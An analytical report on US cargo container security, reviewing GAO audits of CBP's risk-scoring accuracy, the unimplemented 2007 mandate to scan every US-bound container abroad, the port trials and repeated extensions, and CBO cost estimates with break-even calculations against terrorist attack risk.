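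An earlier check would have shown a possible warning sign. The old weight set's true positive rate was about 20 percent from the end of fiscal 2009 through fiscal 2010, while the new set's was generally below 10 percent. GAO warned that the two rates could not be meaningfully compared because CBP had changed how it calculated them. Even with the same method, a lower true positive rate would not prove that the new rules were worse, because CBP could lower the rate just by raising the threshold so that fewer shipments counted as high risk. The old version's lift would also have been 1.75 if its false positive rate was 11.4 percent, but GAO did not publish that rate.

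In 2012, GAO recommended that CBP choose future versions of the weight set based on evidence that they were more effective than the alternatives, including the existing version. It also recommended that CBP set targets for its accuracy measures and check the measures regularly, because without a target nobody could tell whether 6.3 percent was low enough to require a change. DHS agreed to both recommendations. It promised to analyze the effectiveness of new versions by April 2013 and, once CBP had approved a better method, to begin quarterly reviews by September 2013. DHS also said CBP would continue to revise the rules in response to current threats and intelligence, which is reasonable because accuracy in last year's examinations is a poor guide to how well the rules will detect a new method of attack.

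### Evidence since 2012

According to GAO's follow-up, CBP revised its procedures in May 2015, about two years later than it first promised. Staff must now compare any proposed weight set with the existing one before CBP decides whether to adopt it. The procedures also set a performance target, which GAO did not publish. If CBP misses the target two quarters in a row, it must review the weight set for possible changes. GAO described these steps as improvements and asked for nothing further, so both recommendations appear to be closed.

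The newest public evidence on accuracy comes from the 2017 audit, in which GAO reported that the weight set identified contraband better than random inspection in 11 of the 12 quarters from 2013 through 2015, but gave no rates. If the score were no better than random selection, and each quarter independently had an even chance of going either way, a result at least this good would occur about 3 times in 1,000. But the quarters may not be independent, because CBP told GAO in 2012 that it calculated each quarter's rates from a full year of data. If it still did so, neighboring quarters shared most of their data, and one lucky year could have produced several good results.

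The 2017 result is still reasonable evidence that the score was better than chance at finding contraband. It does not show how much better, because a lift of 1.1 and a lift of 10 would both beat random inspection. It is also compatible with the 2012 figure of 1.75, so it is not evidence that the score had improved.

The 2017 audit also states that CBP had assessed the weight set against a target every quarter since 2011, but the 2012 audit found that CBP had set no targets and had not assessed the new version until that summer. The 2012 audit is probably more reliable for those years because GAO was examining the assessments themselves at the time. CBP may have calculated results for some of the earlier quarters retroactively.

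GAO also tried to find out whether the extra data that importers and carriers had been filing since 2009 made the score more accurate. CBP officials believed the data helped but could not isolate the effect because many other factors go into a score. DHS promised to count the potential terrorism matches that CBP had found in the importers' filings but not in the manifests, and expected to finish by February 2018. That count would show whether the new data produced more potential matches, but not whether those matches were correct.

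There appears to be no newer public figure for the true positive or false positive rate. In January 2025, GAO published an audit of the wider maritime security effort, subtitled "Additional Efforts Needed to Assess the Effectiveness of DHS's Approach". If CBP has followed its 2015 procedures, it now has more than 40 quarters of unpublished results for the score.

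## Why was the order to scan every container never carried out?

Congress ordered full scanning in two steps. The SAFE Port Act of October 2006 told DHS to test scanning at three foreign ports and then expand it to all US-bound containers "as soon as possible". The act set no deadline, and DHS could not expand scanning until it determined that the systems met all six requirements, such as a low rate of false alarms and no significant effect on trade.

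In August 2007, the Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act replaced this wording with a ban. Under the current text in the U.S. Code, a container loaded onto a ship at a foreign port on or after July 1, 2012 may not enter the United States unless it first went through both imaging and radiation detection equipment at a foreign port. Military cargo is exempt. DHS can postpone the date for "a port or ports" by two years at a time, with no limit on renewals, if it certifies that at least two of these conditions exist:

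1. Scanning systems are not available to buy and install.
2. The systems give too many false alarms for use in the supply chain.
3. It is not possible to buy, install or operate the systems at ports overseas, for example because of a port's physical layout.
4. The systems cannot work with existing ones where they need to.
5. Using the systems would significantly affect trade capacity and the flow of cargo.
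6. The systems do not adequately alert staff automatically to questionable or high-risk cargo.

The conditions for an extension largely reverse the 2006 requirements. In 2006, DHS could not expand scanning until the systems had passed every test, but from 2007 it had to scan every container by a fixed date unless it could show that the systems failed two of the tests. This moved the burden of proof to DHS but left it with a lot of discretion, because the act does not define a significant effect on trade. An extension takes effect 60 days after DHS reports its evidence to Congress, without needing congressional approval.

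The act also does not specify who should do the scanning or pay for it, as GAO noted in an October 2009 audit. It requires DHS to act consistently with the framework of the World Customs Organization (WCO), the international body of customs services. Under that framework, customs services choose cargo for examination by risk, so opponents could argue that full scanning conflicted with another requirement of the same act.

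Congress set the deadline two months before the 2006 trials began. British customs had agreed to host one because it thought the United States was right to test the idea before deciding. It complained, in a statement printed with U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Report to Congress on Integrated Scanning System Pilots*, that the 2007 act had turned the trial into the first stage of a policy the United States would impose whatever the evidence showed.

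### The case for and against

The technical argument for full scanning is that neither radiation detection nor imaging is enough alone. Caldwell, who had earlier directed GAO's work on the subject, explains in *The 100 Percent Solution* (2016) that a radiation portal monitor can miss nuclear material shielded by lead or another dense material, while an imaging machine can show the shield but cannot detect radiation. Scanning abroad is meant to find a weapon before it reaches a US port. Studies that GAO cited estimated that an attack there with a weapon of mass destruction could cost between $58 billion and $1 trillion.

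One supporter of scanning every container said of the delay, "We're not just missing the boat, we could be missing the bomb," according to Security Magazine's *U.S.-Bound Cargo Screening Delayed Until 2014*. Four years later, at a congressional hearing in July 2016, Representative Janice Hahn of California said that suitable technology already existed and would not slow commerce. According to FreightWaves' *U.S. lawmakers say with new technology, it's time to inspect all inbound*, Hahn also argued that companies would not invest in better scanners as long as DHS kept disparaging the idea. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called the department's reasons for delay "simply unacceptable".

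CBP's Todd Owen replied at the hearing that every imaging machine he had seen still needed a person to find the anomalies. Hahn's point about investment is plausible, but companies had some reason to invest. GAO told Congress in 2012 that DHS had spent more than $200 million on a more advanced radiation monitor before canceling it in July 2011.

Supporters of scanning every container could have made more of the risk score's weaknesses. The score depends on what a smuggler writes in the shipping documents, whereas a full scan does not. In CBP's 2012 figures, more than nine in ten shipments with a potential threat did not have a high score, but those figures appeared five years after Congress voted. Scanning can fail too, since it helps only if someone recognizes the shield. In the ABC News tests, officers imaged a container with a lead-lined pipe and saw nothing unusual.

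DHS opposed the order under both President Bush and President Obama. In April 2009, CBP's acting commissioner, Jayson Ahern, told Congress that the threat of a nuclear weapon in a container was remote and that the country should not protect its seaports at the expense of other kinds of transportation. Caldwell quotes him as adding that "100 percent scanning is not 100 percent security".

Foreign opposition was broad. In May 2008, the European Parliament passed a resolution calling on the United States to repeal the requirement. A month later, the WCO's members unanimously endorsed a resolution warning of unreasonable delays and congested ports. The WCO also sent its senior leaders to Washington to make the case to congressional staff, which a former WCO director told Caldwell was unprecedented. It commissioned a University of Le Havre study, which Biesecker covered for the trade publication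 Defense Daily. Concerns raised in the study included congestion, who would pay, and the huge amount of image data that ports would have to send to the United States.

Five developing countries argued in a 2009 paper to the WCO that scanning would hurt their economies disproportionately. Officials at the WCO and the World Bank told GAO that this might happen because ports without scanners would have to send US-bound cargo through larger ports that had them, at extra cost.

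Many of these governments also objected in principle because full scanning treats every container as equally risky before anyone has looked at the data, and they thought it would take customs officers away from the dangerous ones. British customs reported that its own officers and CBP's had spent most of their time at the trial on innocent cargo. The objection is strong if the number of officers is fixed. It would be weaker if the United States paid for more staff, but the act provided no money for that.

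British customs also pointed out that criminals can break into a container after the check at the export port, hide something in it, and have an accomplice remove it before the check on arrival. Scanning before loading would not stop this, but neither would the targeted examinations at foreign ports that British customs preferred. The argument therefore supports checking containers on arrival as well, but not choosing targeting over full scanning abroad.

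Other countries could also impose the same rule on American exports. The European Commission and Honduran officials told GAO that they might do so. CBP officials said it would be hard to tell where each export container was going, so a requirement from even a few countries might force CBP to scan all exports.

Full scanning could also weaken CBP's existing programs. Companies join the trusted-trader program partly to avoid examinations, and three of the six members GAO interviewed said they or others would have less reason to belong if CBP scanned every container. CBP disagreed, pointing to benefits that would remain, such as those for trucks from Canada and Mexico. Officials in Singapore and South Korea said the United States would have to choose between full scanning and the Container Security Initiative.

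### The trials at seven ports

CBP and the Departments of Energy and State announced the trials, called the Secure Freight Initiative, in December 2006. Qasim in Pakistan, Puerto Cortes in Honduras and Southampton in Britain were to scan every US-bound container. CBP also approached four larger or more complex ports, but the host governments agreed only to limited trials.

At a typical site, a truck entering the port drove through a radiation portal monitor and an imaging machine while a camera read the container's number. Software linked the results to any information in ATS, and a CBP officer at the port or in the United States reviewed everything on one screen. The process took three to five minutes, plus another five to ten if a radiation alarm required a check with a handheld device. As under the Container Security Initiative, only the host country's officers could open a container.

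The scanning rates in this table come from GAO's 2009 audit. They are averages for the months of operation through May 2009.

| Port | Trial operations | US-bound containers, fiscal 2008 | Share through radiation monitors | Share imaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qasim, Pakistan | From October 2007 | 29,191 | 85 percent | 86 percent |
| Puerto Cortes, Honduras | From October 2007 | 188,438 | 76 percent | 78 percent |
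| Southampton, Britain | From October 2007 | 20,687 | 54 percent | 56 percent |
| Hong Kong | January 2008 to April 2009 | 894,080 | 3 percent | 3 percent |
| Busan, South Korea | From March 2009 | 720,582 | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| Salalah, Oman | Never began | 55,053 | None | None |
| Singapore | Never began | Not reported | None | None |

No port scanned every container. The three ports that scanned most of their containers shipped only 2.4 percent of the US-bound total between them, while Hong Kong and Busan shipped 16.6 percent. If all five had kept up their scanning rates for a full year, they would have imaged about 250,000, or 2.5 percent, of the 9.8 million containers that came to the United States in fiscal 2008.

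Trials at the small ports showed that scanning need not slow traffic. Southampton handled a record number of containers during its trial, with no shipping delays. Exports from Qasim to the United States rose as shippers rerouted containers there, hoping for faster clearance on arrival. U.S. Customs and Border Protection concluded in 2008 that full scanning was possible "on a limited scale" at ports that handled few containers and received most of them by truck.

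The low scanning rates in Hong Kong and Busan are weak evidence about how many containers a large port could scan, because neither port tried to scan them all. Hong Kong ran the trial at one of its nine terminals and Busan at one of eight, and CBP had already picked out most of the containers they scanned as high risk. The rates therefore mainly reflect what the two governments would agree to.

### Why so many containers missed the scanners

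The most serious obstacle was transshipment, in which a container arrives on one ship and leaves on another. Such a container never passes through the port's gate, where the scanners were. To scan it, the terminal would have to lift it onto a truck, drive it to the scanner and bring it back, and it may be in port for only a short time. According to port officials, transshipped containers made up about 50 percent of US-bound containers at Hong Kong, 87 percent at Singapore and 99 percent at Salalah.

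Southampton handled few transshipped containers, but finding a way to check them still took months. The terminal operator refused to send them back through the gate, so American officers went to a separate area and checked them with handheld radiation detectors. British customs had imaging equipment nearby, but British privacy law let customs officials share an image only if the container posed a risk, such as by setting off a radiation alarm. A well-shielded weapon would probably not have set off an alarm, so CBP would not have received the image that was supposed to reveal the shielding.

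At Salalah, GAO watched American engineers test mobile radiation detectors meant to check transshipped containers as they came off the ship. The detectors might have solved part of the problem, but they did not produce images, so they could not have satisfied the law by themselves. Ahern testified in 2009 that no proven technology existed for scanning transshipped containers.

Containers that arrived by rail also bypassed the gate. At Southampton, the terminal operator paid about $60 per container to truck them through the scanners. It stopped in April 2008, which ended the scanning of rail containers there.

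Some containers went unscanned because truck drivers declined to go through the imaging machines. The machines emit radiation to make their pictures, and officials at five of the seven ports raised concerns about the safety of drivers and other workers. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) held meetings and handed out independent research showing that the equipment was safe, but Hong Kong and Busan still insisted that drivers be free to refuse. Refusals had a large effect in Hong Kong, where a driver might pass the scanner several times a day. From January 11 to February 24, 2008, 8,029 US-bound containers came through the gate with the equipment there, and only 2,416 (30 percent) went through the scanners. CBP reported that health and safety rules in many other countries prohibited drive-through imaging altogether.

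Breakdowns reduced the rates further. Hong Kong's system was out of service for 450 hours in its first 52 days of testing, more than a third of the time, although it worked properly once the manufacturer sent more technicians. At Southampton, condensation in rainy weather ruined the part of the imaging machine that produces X-rays, and replacing it took almost two weeks. Extreme heat caused failures at Qasim, but scanning continued on spare equipment during repairs. These problems seem easier to solve than transshipment, provided someone pays for spare machines and technicians.

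Some of the images were unusable. GAO saw trucks in Hong Kong drive through too fast for a clear image, and CBP officers in Long Beach showed it similar images from other trial ports, including one that was missing a third of the container. If CBP considered such a container high risk, it had to take another image in the United States. The rates in the table may count these failed images, in which case the share of containers with a usable scan was lower.

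CBP's systems could not separate the results by truck, rail and transshipment, so it is impossible to tell how much each obstacle contributed to Southampton's low rate of 54 to 56 percent.

Containers also often reached the port days before companies had to file their data, so an officer looking at a scan might not know what the container was supposed to hold, or even whether it was going to the United States. CBP asked terminals and host governments for basic details to fill the gap, but EU rules limited what British customs could share. At Southampton, the imaging portal was too low for British trucks, which can be nearly a foot taller than American ones. At Puerto Cortes, crime on the road to the port restricted CBP staff to daytime shifts, six days a week, so containers with the more common kind of radiation alarm had to wait for the next shift.

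### What the host governments wanted

CBP cannot require foreign ports to scan containers, so full scanning requires the host country's consent and usually its staff. Officials in Asia, Europe and the Middle East told GAO that the scanning mainly protected the United States, so their countries should not have to pay for it.

British customs withdrew its officers from the Southampton trial when its six-month commitment ended in April 2008. It wanted them back on work such as intercepting drugs and smuggled cigarettes. CBP staff and the terminal operator kept the scanners running, but the CBP staff found it harder to get British officers to open suspicious containers.

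Hong Kong ended its trial a year later. Its port officials saw no improvement in their own security and thought that installing scanners at every terminal would cost too much and slow the port. They also cited CBP statistics showing that scanned containers did not clear faster. A year earlier, CBP had told Congress that early results were promising and that containers with scan data were less likely to need examination in the United States, but British customs had reported that its exporters found no sign of the promised benefit. Hong Kong's later evidence is probably the better guide because it came from CBP's own statistics.

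Singapore signed an agreement in December 2007 but insisted that CBP remove the equipment after six months. The two sides then agreed that the likely disruption outweighed the benefits and canceled the trial before it began. At Salalah, port managers wanted to know how large the trial would be, how long it would last and what would count as success. By late 2009, the trial still had no start date.

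Pakistan and Honduras were more willing, apparently because they had more to gain. Pakistan paid to build its inspection site, and the port of Qasim attracted additional trade. Honduran officials said the images helped them find drugs and other contraband, and they wanted the program to continue. This suggests a host country will support scanning if it can use the results itself. But Hong Kong and Singapore depended on moving containers quickly between ships, and CBP had little to offer them in return for slowing down.

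State Department officials told GAO that the dispute also hindered unrelated negotiations on American farm exports and chemical registration, because foreign governments kept bringing up the scanning requirement.

### The feasibility study that DHS did not do

The 2006 act required DHS to describe the trials and to analyze whether scanning could expand to the other ports in the Container Security Initiative, including the construction each would need, the cost, and the effect on processing times. CBP said its June 2008 report met the requirement for this analysis. GAO disagreed because the report did not analyze the construction or costs for those ports, and CBP acknowledged that it had not done this work.

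GAO recommended a proper feasibility study, a full estimate of costs, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of full scanning with those of the alternatives. DHS argued that it had already done most of this and that the Congressional Budget Office was better suited to compare costs and benefits. GAO replied that CBP was better suited to do the analysis because it knew the ports and worked with foreign customs services every day.

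In August 2010, Thompson and two other House Democrats gave DHS less than two weeks to list the barriers at each port, and until the end of September to provide a schedule for carrying out the order, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Congressmen Set Aug. 17 Date for DHS to Spell Out Barriers* (2010). By February 2012, GAO reported, CBP still had neither assessed whether full scanning was feasible nor identified alternatives.

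DHS may have been right that scanning every container was unworkable. The transshipment figures alone are strong evidence that it was unworkable at Singapore and Salalah. But without the study, DHS could not distinguish ports where scanning was impractical from ports where it was merely expensive or unpopular. That distinction mattered because the law allows extensions for individual ports. DHS could have required scanning at ports where most containers arrive by truck and exempted ports that mainly move containers between ships.

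CBP considered granting extensions port by port. Its staff estimated that surveying each port would take about two weeks, not counting the report to Congress. With 611 ports shipping to the United States in fiscal 2008, one survey team would have needed more than 23 years. International organizations also warned that a port with an exemption could take business from a neighboring port that had paid for scanners. In September 2009, DHS officials told GAO that the surveys were unnecessary because the conditions on trade and automatic alerts applied at every port and justified a single extension for all of them.

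In January 2009, four international terminal operators formed a group that proposed to buy and run scanners at its members' own terminals and charge customers a fee, while American officials reviewed the images. The group thought the equipment could be in place in about 18 months. CBP rejected the plan, partly because terminal operators want to move containers quickly and might not review the results carefully. That concern was reasonable for radiation alarms, which the operators would have resolved with local officials, but less so for the images. The plan left out transshipped containers, so it would not have achieved full scanning, but it could still have shown what share of containers could be scanned at a price shippers would pay.

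DHS decided in April 2009 to scan all containers only at selected ports on high-risk routes instead. It did not choose an option that would have covered 70 ports that shipped more than 90 percent of US-bound containers. CBP scaled back even the smaller plan, and by February 2012 it had cut the Secure Freight Initiative from six ports to one.

### The extensions since 2012

Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano granted the first extension in a letter to Congress on May 2, 2012, which moved the deadline to July 2014. According to FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*, her reasons were that scanning would have a "significant and negative impact" on trade (condition 5 in the law) and that foreign ports lacked the space and layout to send cargo through the machines (condition 3). In 2009, DHS had planned to rely on the lack of automatic alerts (condition 6) instead of the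 lack of space. A claim about space at every foreign port seems to need more evidence about individual ports, which the missing study should have provided.

Congress had already signaled that it would not insist on full scanning. A report accompanying the department's fiscal 2010 budget acknowledged that it was "not feasible", at least for now, and would cost too much even if it were. Two bills would have relaxed the order, but neither changed the law. One would have delayed the deadline by three years and required either imaging or radiation detection instead of both. The other would have dropped the order if DHS certified that its existing programs were sufficient.

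Napolitano's successor, Jeh Johnson, sent the second extension to Congress on May 5, 2014. SecurityInfoWatch reported that he moved the deadline to 2016 and again cited harm to trade and the flow of cargo. He also wrote that full compliance was "highly improbable, hugely expensive" even in the long term, according to the American Association of Port Authorities (AAPA). He promised to increase scanning abroad, especially of high-risk cargo. In a joint letter published by AAFA (2014), an apparel and footwear trade association, manufacturers, farmers, retailers and shipping companies supported the extension and asked Congress to repeal the order.

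In May 2016 Johnson granted a third extension, until 2018, but this time he said that he had committed the department to work toward full scanning. DHS asked companies and other organizations how to achieve it and received about 30 responses. But the practical objections had not changed. At the July hearing, Owen cited transshipment, lack of space and the need for people to read every image. Four years after the original deadline for scanning every container, CBP was examining about 104,000 a year at foreign ports, around 1 percent of those coming to the United States.

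In October 2018, Congress gave DHS a year to ask companies for better scanning technology and told it to ask again at least every five years, but it neither repealed nor enforced the order. That law concerns American ports, so it does not move scanning overseas. A January 2021 law required a plan for imaging all vehicles at land crossings, but it also left the order for sea containers in place.

The order was still in Title 6 of the U.S. Code in a version available in May 2026, so unless Congress has changed it since, it remains the law in December 2026. It is less clear whether a valid extension is in force. Keeping the extension in force would have required renewals in 2018, 2020, 2022, 2024 and 2026, with the latest running until July 2028. A short search found no notice of any of them, although DHS may well have sent them to Congress without publicity. If DHS missed a renewal, the ban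 on unscanned containers has taken effect, and CBP has been violating it by letting in millions of containers a year.

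## What would scanning every container cost, and when would it be worth it?

DHS told Congress that scanning every container would cost too much, but it never produced a complete estimate. The best public figures come from a 2016 CBO study that compared five options. Options 1 and 2 would meet the 2007 order by scanning every container abroad. Under options 3 to 5, which would not meet the order, CBP would image more containers after they reached the United States.

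| Option | Ports covered | Share of containers checked | Cost per container | Ten-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scan at all foreign ports | 453, in 130 countries | 100 percent | $150 to $220 | $22 billion to $32 billion |
| 2. Scan at the busiest foreign ports | 121 | 100 percent, with 3 percent rerouted | $80 to $150 | $12 billion to $22 billion |
| 3. Double imaging at US ports | Not specified | About 10 percent | Not given | $1 billion to $2 billion extra |
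| 4. Image at all US ports | 74 | 100 percent | Not given | $4 billion to $8 billion extra |
| 5. Image at the busiest US ports | 32 | 99.7 percent | Not given | $4 billion to $7 billion extra |

The estimates are in 2015 dollars and are based on traffic growing by 2.5 percent a year. The high figure for Option 1 is based on current equipment and procedures, and the low one on faster procedures or technology that CBP could introduce within several years. CBO expected the existing system, which imaged about 5 percent of containers, to cost $1.3 billion over the same ten years, so Option 1 would cost 17 to 25 times as much.

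### Why scanning abroad costs more

Small ports account for much of the cost because each needs a scanner and people to run it, however few containers it loads. Option 2 leaves out 332 foreign ports that together load only 3 percent of US-bound containers, or about three a day at the average port. This saves about $10 billion over ten years, which is more than $2,000 for each container those ports would have loaded. Companies that use them would have to send their goods through a larger port.

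US ports are cheaper to equip because there are fewer of them and they already have radiation portal monitors, so CBP would need to add only imaging. CBO's figures for Option 1 imply nearly 150 million containers over the decade. On that basis, Option 4 would cost very roughly $30 to $60 per additional container imaged.

In an earlier academic paper, *Preventing the Importation of Illicit Nuclear Materials in Shipping Containers*, Wein, Wilkins and colleagues (2006) modeled which inspection strategy would be most likely to detect a nuclear weapon within limits on spending and congestion. They estimated that a high chance of detection would cost several billion dollars a year at US ports and about five times as much overseas. That is similar to the gap in CBO's estimates, where Option 1 costs four to five and a half times as much as Option 4. The model's dollar amounts are much higher than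 CBO's, probably because it requires a given chance of detection and includes opening some containers by hand.

CBP's own estimates were cruder, and it acknowledged that they were rough. GAO reported that in December 2008 CBP put the cost of building and equipping one scanning lane at $9.7 million and thought foreign ports would need about 2,100 lanes, for a total of about $20 billion. That is nearly as much as CBO's low estimate for Option 1, which also includes ten years of operation, so the two are hard to reconcile. CBP separately estimated that equipping 70 ports, which shipped more than 90 percent of the containers, would cost $1.6 billion. At $9.7 million each, that would buy only 165 lanes. It is hard to believe that the last tenth of the traffic would need more than 1,900 lanes, though it may well be the most expensive to scan.

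Other countries could raise the cost by demanding that the United States scan its exports. CBO estimated that this would bring the total to between $37 billion and $63 billion for Option 1 and between $27 billion and $53 billion for Option 2. The increase is $15 billion to $31 billion in both cases because CBP would be scanning the same exports. Imaging containers on arrival could avoid such demands, since it would require nothing of foreign ports.

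These figures are a decade old. Consumer prices have risen by more than a third since 2015, so Option 1 would cost at least $30 billion to $43 billion today if the price of scanners and staff has risen at the same rate. There appears to be no newer official estimate for sea containers, but CBO (2023) estimated the cost of a bill that would have required CBP to inspect 90 percent of commercial vehicles entering the country by land. It identified construction, equipment, maintenance and staff as the main costs, but was unsure how the layout of each crossing would affect them. That uncertainty would be greater at 453 foreign seaports.

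### Delays could cost more than the scanners

*Securing the Containerized Supply Chain* (Bakshi and Gans, 2010) cites an estimate that each day of delay costs nearly 0.5 percent of a container's value. For a container worth $50,000, that is almost $250, more than CBO's highest price for a scan. When it was objecting to the 10+2 rule, the National Association of Manufacturers claimed that each day of delay would cost trade $5.67 billion a year. The group had reason to choose a high number, but even half that amount would roughly equal Option 1's annual cost.

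The best evidence on delays comes from *Estimating the Operational Impact of Container Inspections at International Ports* (Bakshi, Flynn and Gans, 2011). The study uses arrival and departure records for more than 900,000 containers at two of the world's largest container terminals during one month in autumn 2006. Bakshi, Flynn and Gans simulated inspections using these records and counted a container as delayed if its simulated inspection ended after its actual departure time.

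The first simulation tested the method that CBP's partners used at foreign ports. In the last 24 hours before loading, a crane pulls a selected container out of the stack, and a truck takes it to an inspection station. The check takes 20 minutes on average, so one station can handle about 72 containers a day. At Terminal A, there were almost no delays when the station checked 4 percent of US-bound containers. At 5 percent, about 16 percent of the selected containers missed their ships, by nearly seven hours on average. At 7 percent, almost all the selected containers missed their ships. Terminal B had more than twice as many US-bound containers, and one station there was overwhelmed at 2 percent.

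The alternative was a quick scan of every container as it entered the terminal, whether by truck or by ship. A truck would carry the container through a radiation portal monitor and an X-ray machine in 25 seconds. The researchers assumed that the monitor would raise an alarm for 5 percent of containers and the X-ray machine, independently, for 1 percent. On those assumptions, 5.95 percent of containers, or 1 − (0.95 × 0.99), would need a second check. That check would take 90 seconds on average, and a more powerful X-ray machine would be on standby for the few cases still in doubt.

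| | Slow check of selected containers | Quick scan of all containers |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection stations | 1 | 9 for the first scan, 1 for the second |
| Share of US-bound containers checked | 5 percent at A, 1.5 percent at B | 100 percent |
| Average time per check | 20 minutes | 25 seconds, plus 90 seconds for about 6 percent |
| Cost per container checked | $109 at A, $131 at B | $2.97 at A, $2.54 at B |

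With the quick scan, no US-bound container at Terminal A missed its ship. Containers stayed there for almost four days on average, which left plenty of time for a second check. The line at the gate averaged less than one truck, although it reached 145 at the month's busiest moment. The researchers thought an appointment system for trucks could reduce such peaks.

The price of less than $3 is far below CBO's $80 to $220, partly because the quick method scans all of a terminal's traffic, including containers going to other countries, and spreads the cost over all of it. If only US-bound containers covered the cost, the price would be about $23 at Terminal A, where they made up 13 percent of traffic, and $8 at Terminal B, where they made up 31 percent. The estimate also leaves out the cost of land. Both terminals are busy enough to spread the cost of each machine over a great many containers,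 and small ports would pay much more per container.

The simulation also assumes that software reads the images. Labor for the first scan costs one cent per container, based on four employees each earning $10,000 a year. In the port trials, where officers read the images, scanning took three to five minutes. At that speed, a terminal receiving 500 containers an hour would need 25 to 42 officers on duty at all times. If an officer's time cost $60 an hour, this would add $3 to $5 per container. That would at least double the price but leave it far below CBO's figure, although finding enough officers might be harder than paying them.

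The assumption about software was optimistic in 2011, and CBP still needed people to read every image in 2016. The assumption may become more realistic as CBP makes its images available to AI models.

Bakshi and colleagues give good reason to doubt that full scanning must congest large terminals, but they took 100 percent coverage as given and did not test whether it would be worth the money. Because the equipment's detection rates are classified, they relied on an outside security expert's experience and argued that the quick method should miss no more than the slow one. Few ports had tried scanning containers as they came off a ship, which full coverage would require.

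RAND's *Revisiting 100% Inspection* (2012) accepted that the simulation had shown global inspection to be possible. It objected that total costs would far exceed the cost of the equipment, because new rules could lead companies to change the ports they use and the countries they buy from. Neither CBP nor CBO has published an estimate of that cost.

### How much damage an attack would do

The benefit of scanning depends on how much damage it prevents. GAO cites a range of $58 billion to $1 trillion, which comes from two very different exercises.

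The $58 billion figure comes from a 2002 war game with 85 leaders from government and industry. According to RFID Journal's *War Game Exposes Cargo Threat*, the scenario included a bomb that traveled to Chicago by train and exploded in a rail yard. In response, the players closed every US port for eight days, which created a 92-day backlog and cost American companies an estimated $58 billion. Much of this cost came from the decision to close the ports, so a shorter closure would presumably have cost less.

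The $1 trillion figure comes from *Considering the Effects of a Catastrophic Terrorist Attack* (Meade and Molander, 2006), which describes a scenario of an attack on the Port of Long Beach. Bakshi and colleagues cite a third estimate, of $55 billion to $220 billion in losses from a nuclear explosion in a port.

If closing the ports causes much of the damage, a good plan for reopening them could save a lot of money even if it prevented no attacks. Bakshi and colleagues point out that scanning could also help ports resume work sooner, because stored images could show where a weapon had entered the supply chain.

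### The break-even point

Spending on scanning pays for itself if it costs less than the damage it can be expected to prevent. The smallest reduction in risk that would justify the cost is therefore:

required cut in the yearly chance of an attack = yearly cost / damage from one attack

With Option 1's lowest cost and damage of $1 trillion, this is $2.2 billion / $1,000 billion, or 0.22 percentage points. The next table applies the formula to other costs and amounts of damage, with CBO's ten-year costs divided evenly among the years and costs to companies left out.

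| Option | Yearly cost | Cut needed if damage is $58 billion | If $220 billion | If $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. All foreign ports | $2.2 billion to $3.2 billion | 3.8 to 5.5 points | 1.0 to 1.5 | 0.22 to 0.32 |
| 1, plus scanning US exports | $3.7 billion to $6.3 billion | 6.4 to 10.9 | 1.7 to 2.9 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| 2. Busiest foreign ports | $1.2 billion to $2.2 billion | 2.1 to 3.8 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.12 to 0.22 |
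| 4. All US ports | $0.4 billion to $0.8 billion | 0.7 to 1.4 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.04 to 0.08 |

Option 1 therefore has to cut the yearly chance of an attack by between 0.2 and 5.5 percentage points, which is equivalent to preventing one attack about every 450 years at the low end and about every 18 years at the high end.

Scanning cannot save more than the loss expected without it. Suppose the yearly chance of a $1 trillion attack by container is 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is then $1 billion a year, so Option 1 would not be worth $2.2 billion even if it stopped every attack. Option 4 would be worth its cost if it stopped 40 to 80 percent of attacks. Nobody knows the true chance. CBP's acting commissioner called the threat remote in 2009, but that could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, and whether scanning is worth its cost depends on which it is.

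Martonosi, Ortiz and Willis took the same approach to full scanning at American ports in *Evaluating the Viability of 100 Per Cent Container Inspection at America's Ports* (2005). They calculated how likely an attack would have to be to justify the extra cost, and concluded that full scanning was cost-effective only if the likelihood of an attack or the damage from one was quite high. Even then, they warned, the cost of land and labor could make full scanning infeasible unless the technology improved significantly.

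Option 4 has a serious drawback. It checks containers only on arrival, so a weapon could explode in a US port before anyone had imaged its container. The $1 trillion estimate is for this kind of attack. Imaging on arrival would be more useful against a bomb on its way to an inland city, like the one in the war game. Option 4 costs 18 to 25 percent as much as Option 1, so it would still stop more attacks per dollar if it stopped more than a quarter as many.

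If CBP already imaged every container on arrival, moving the checks abroad would cost roughly another $1.8 billion to $2.4 billion a year. The extra spending would have to be justified mainly by preventing attacks on the arrival ports themselves. If such an attack would cause $1 trillion in damage, moving the checks would have to cut its yearly probability by another 0.18 to 0.24 percentage points to break even.

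CBO expected imaging every container to also help CBP find ordinary contraband and irregular shipments. If these finds were worth a hypothetical $500 million a year, Option 4 might pay for itself without preventing any attacks. Option 1 would still have to cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion attack by at least 0.17 percentage points to break even. The case for imaging at home therefore depends much less on guesses about nuclear terrorism.

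### When smugglers use another route

Scanning can reduce the chance of an attack by finding a weapon or by deterring terrorists from trying. *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight* (Haphuriwat, Bier and Willis, 2011) uses a game-theory model of a terrorist's decision and finds that deterrence would probably require inspecting every container unless the United States could credibly threaten severe retaliation, in which case partial inspection might be enough. *Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons* (Shan and Zhuang, 2014) extends the model and points out that terrorists might not believe a threat made in advance, so it might fail to deter them. This strengthens the argument for full inspection, because the government would have to rely more on detection if it could not rely on threats.

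But a terrorist who gives up on containers may still attack by another route. The alternatives CBO lists include trucks and trains from Mexico and Canada, tunnels, private yachts, aircraft and other kinds of commercial ships. RAND argued that these routes, together with the limits of the detectors, would severely reduce the effect of full scanning on a terrorist's decision.

The break-even formula can include this switching:

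cut in the chance of an attack = chance of an attack by container × share that scanning stops × (1 − share of those that succeed by another route)

Suppose scanning stops 80 percent of container attacks, either by finding the weapon or by deterring the attacker, and each attack would do $1 trillion of damage. The table shows how high the yearly chance of an attack by container must be before each option pays for itself.

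| Share of stopped attacks that succeed by another route | Option 1: all foreign ports | Option 4: all US ports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 to 0.40 percent | 0.05 to 0.10 percent |
| Half | 0.55 to 0.80 percent | 0.10 to 0.20 percent |
| Nine in ten | 2.8 to 4.0 percent | 0.5 to 1.0 percent |

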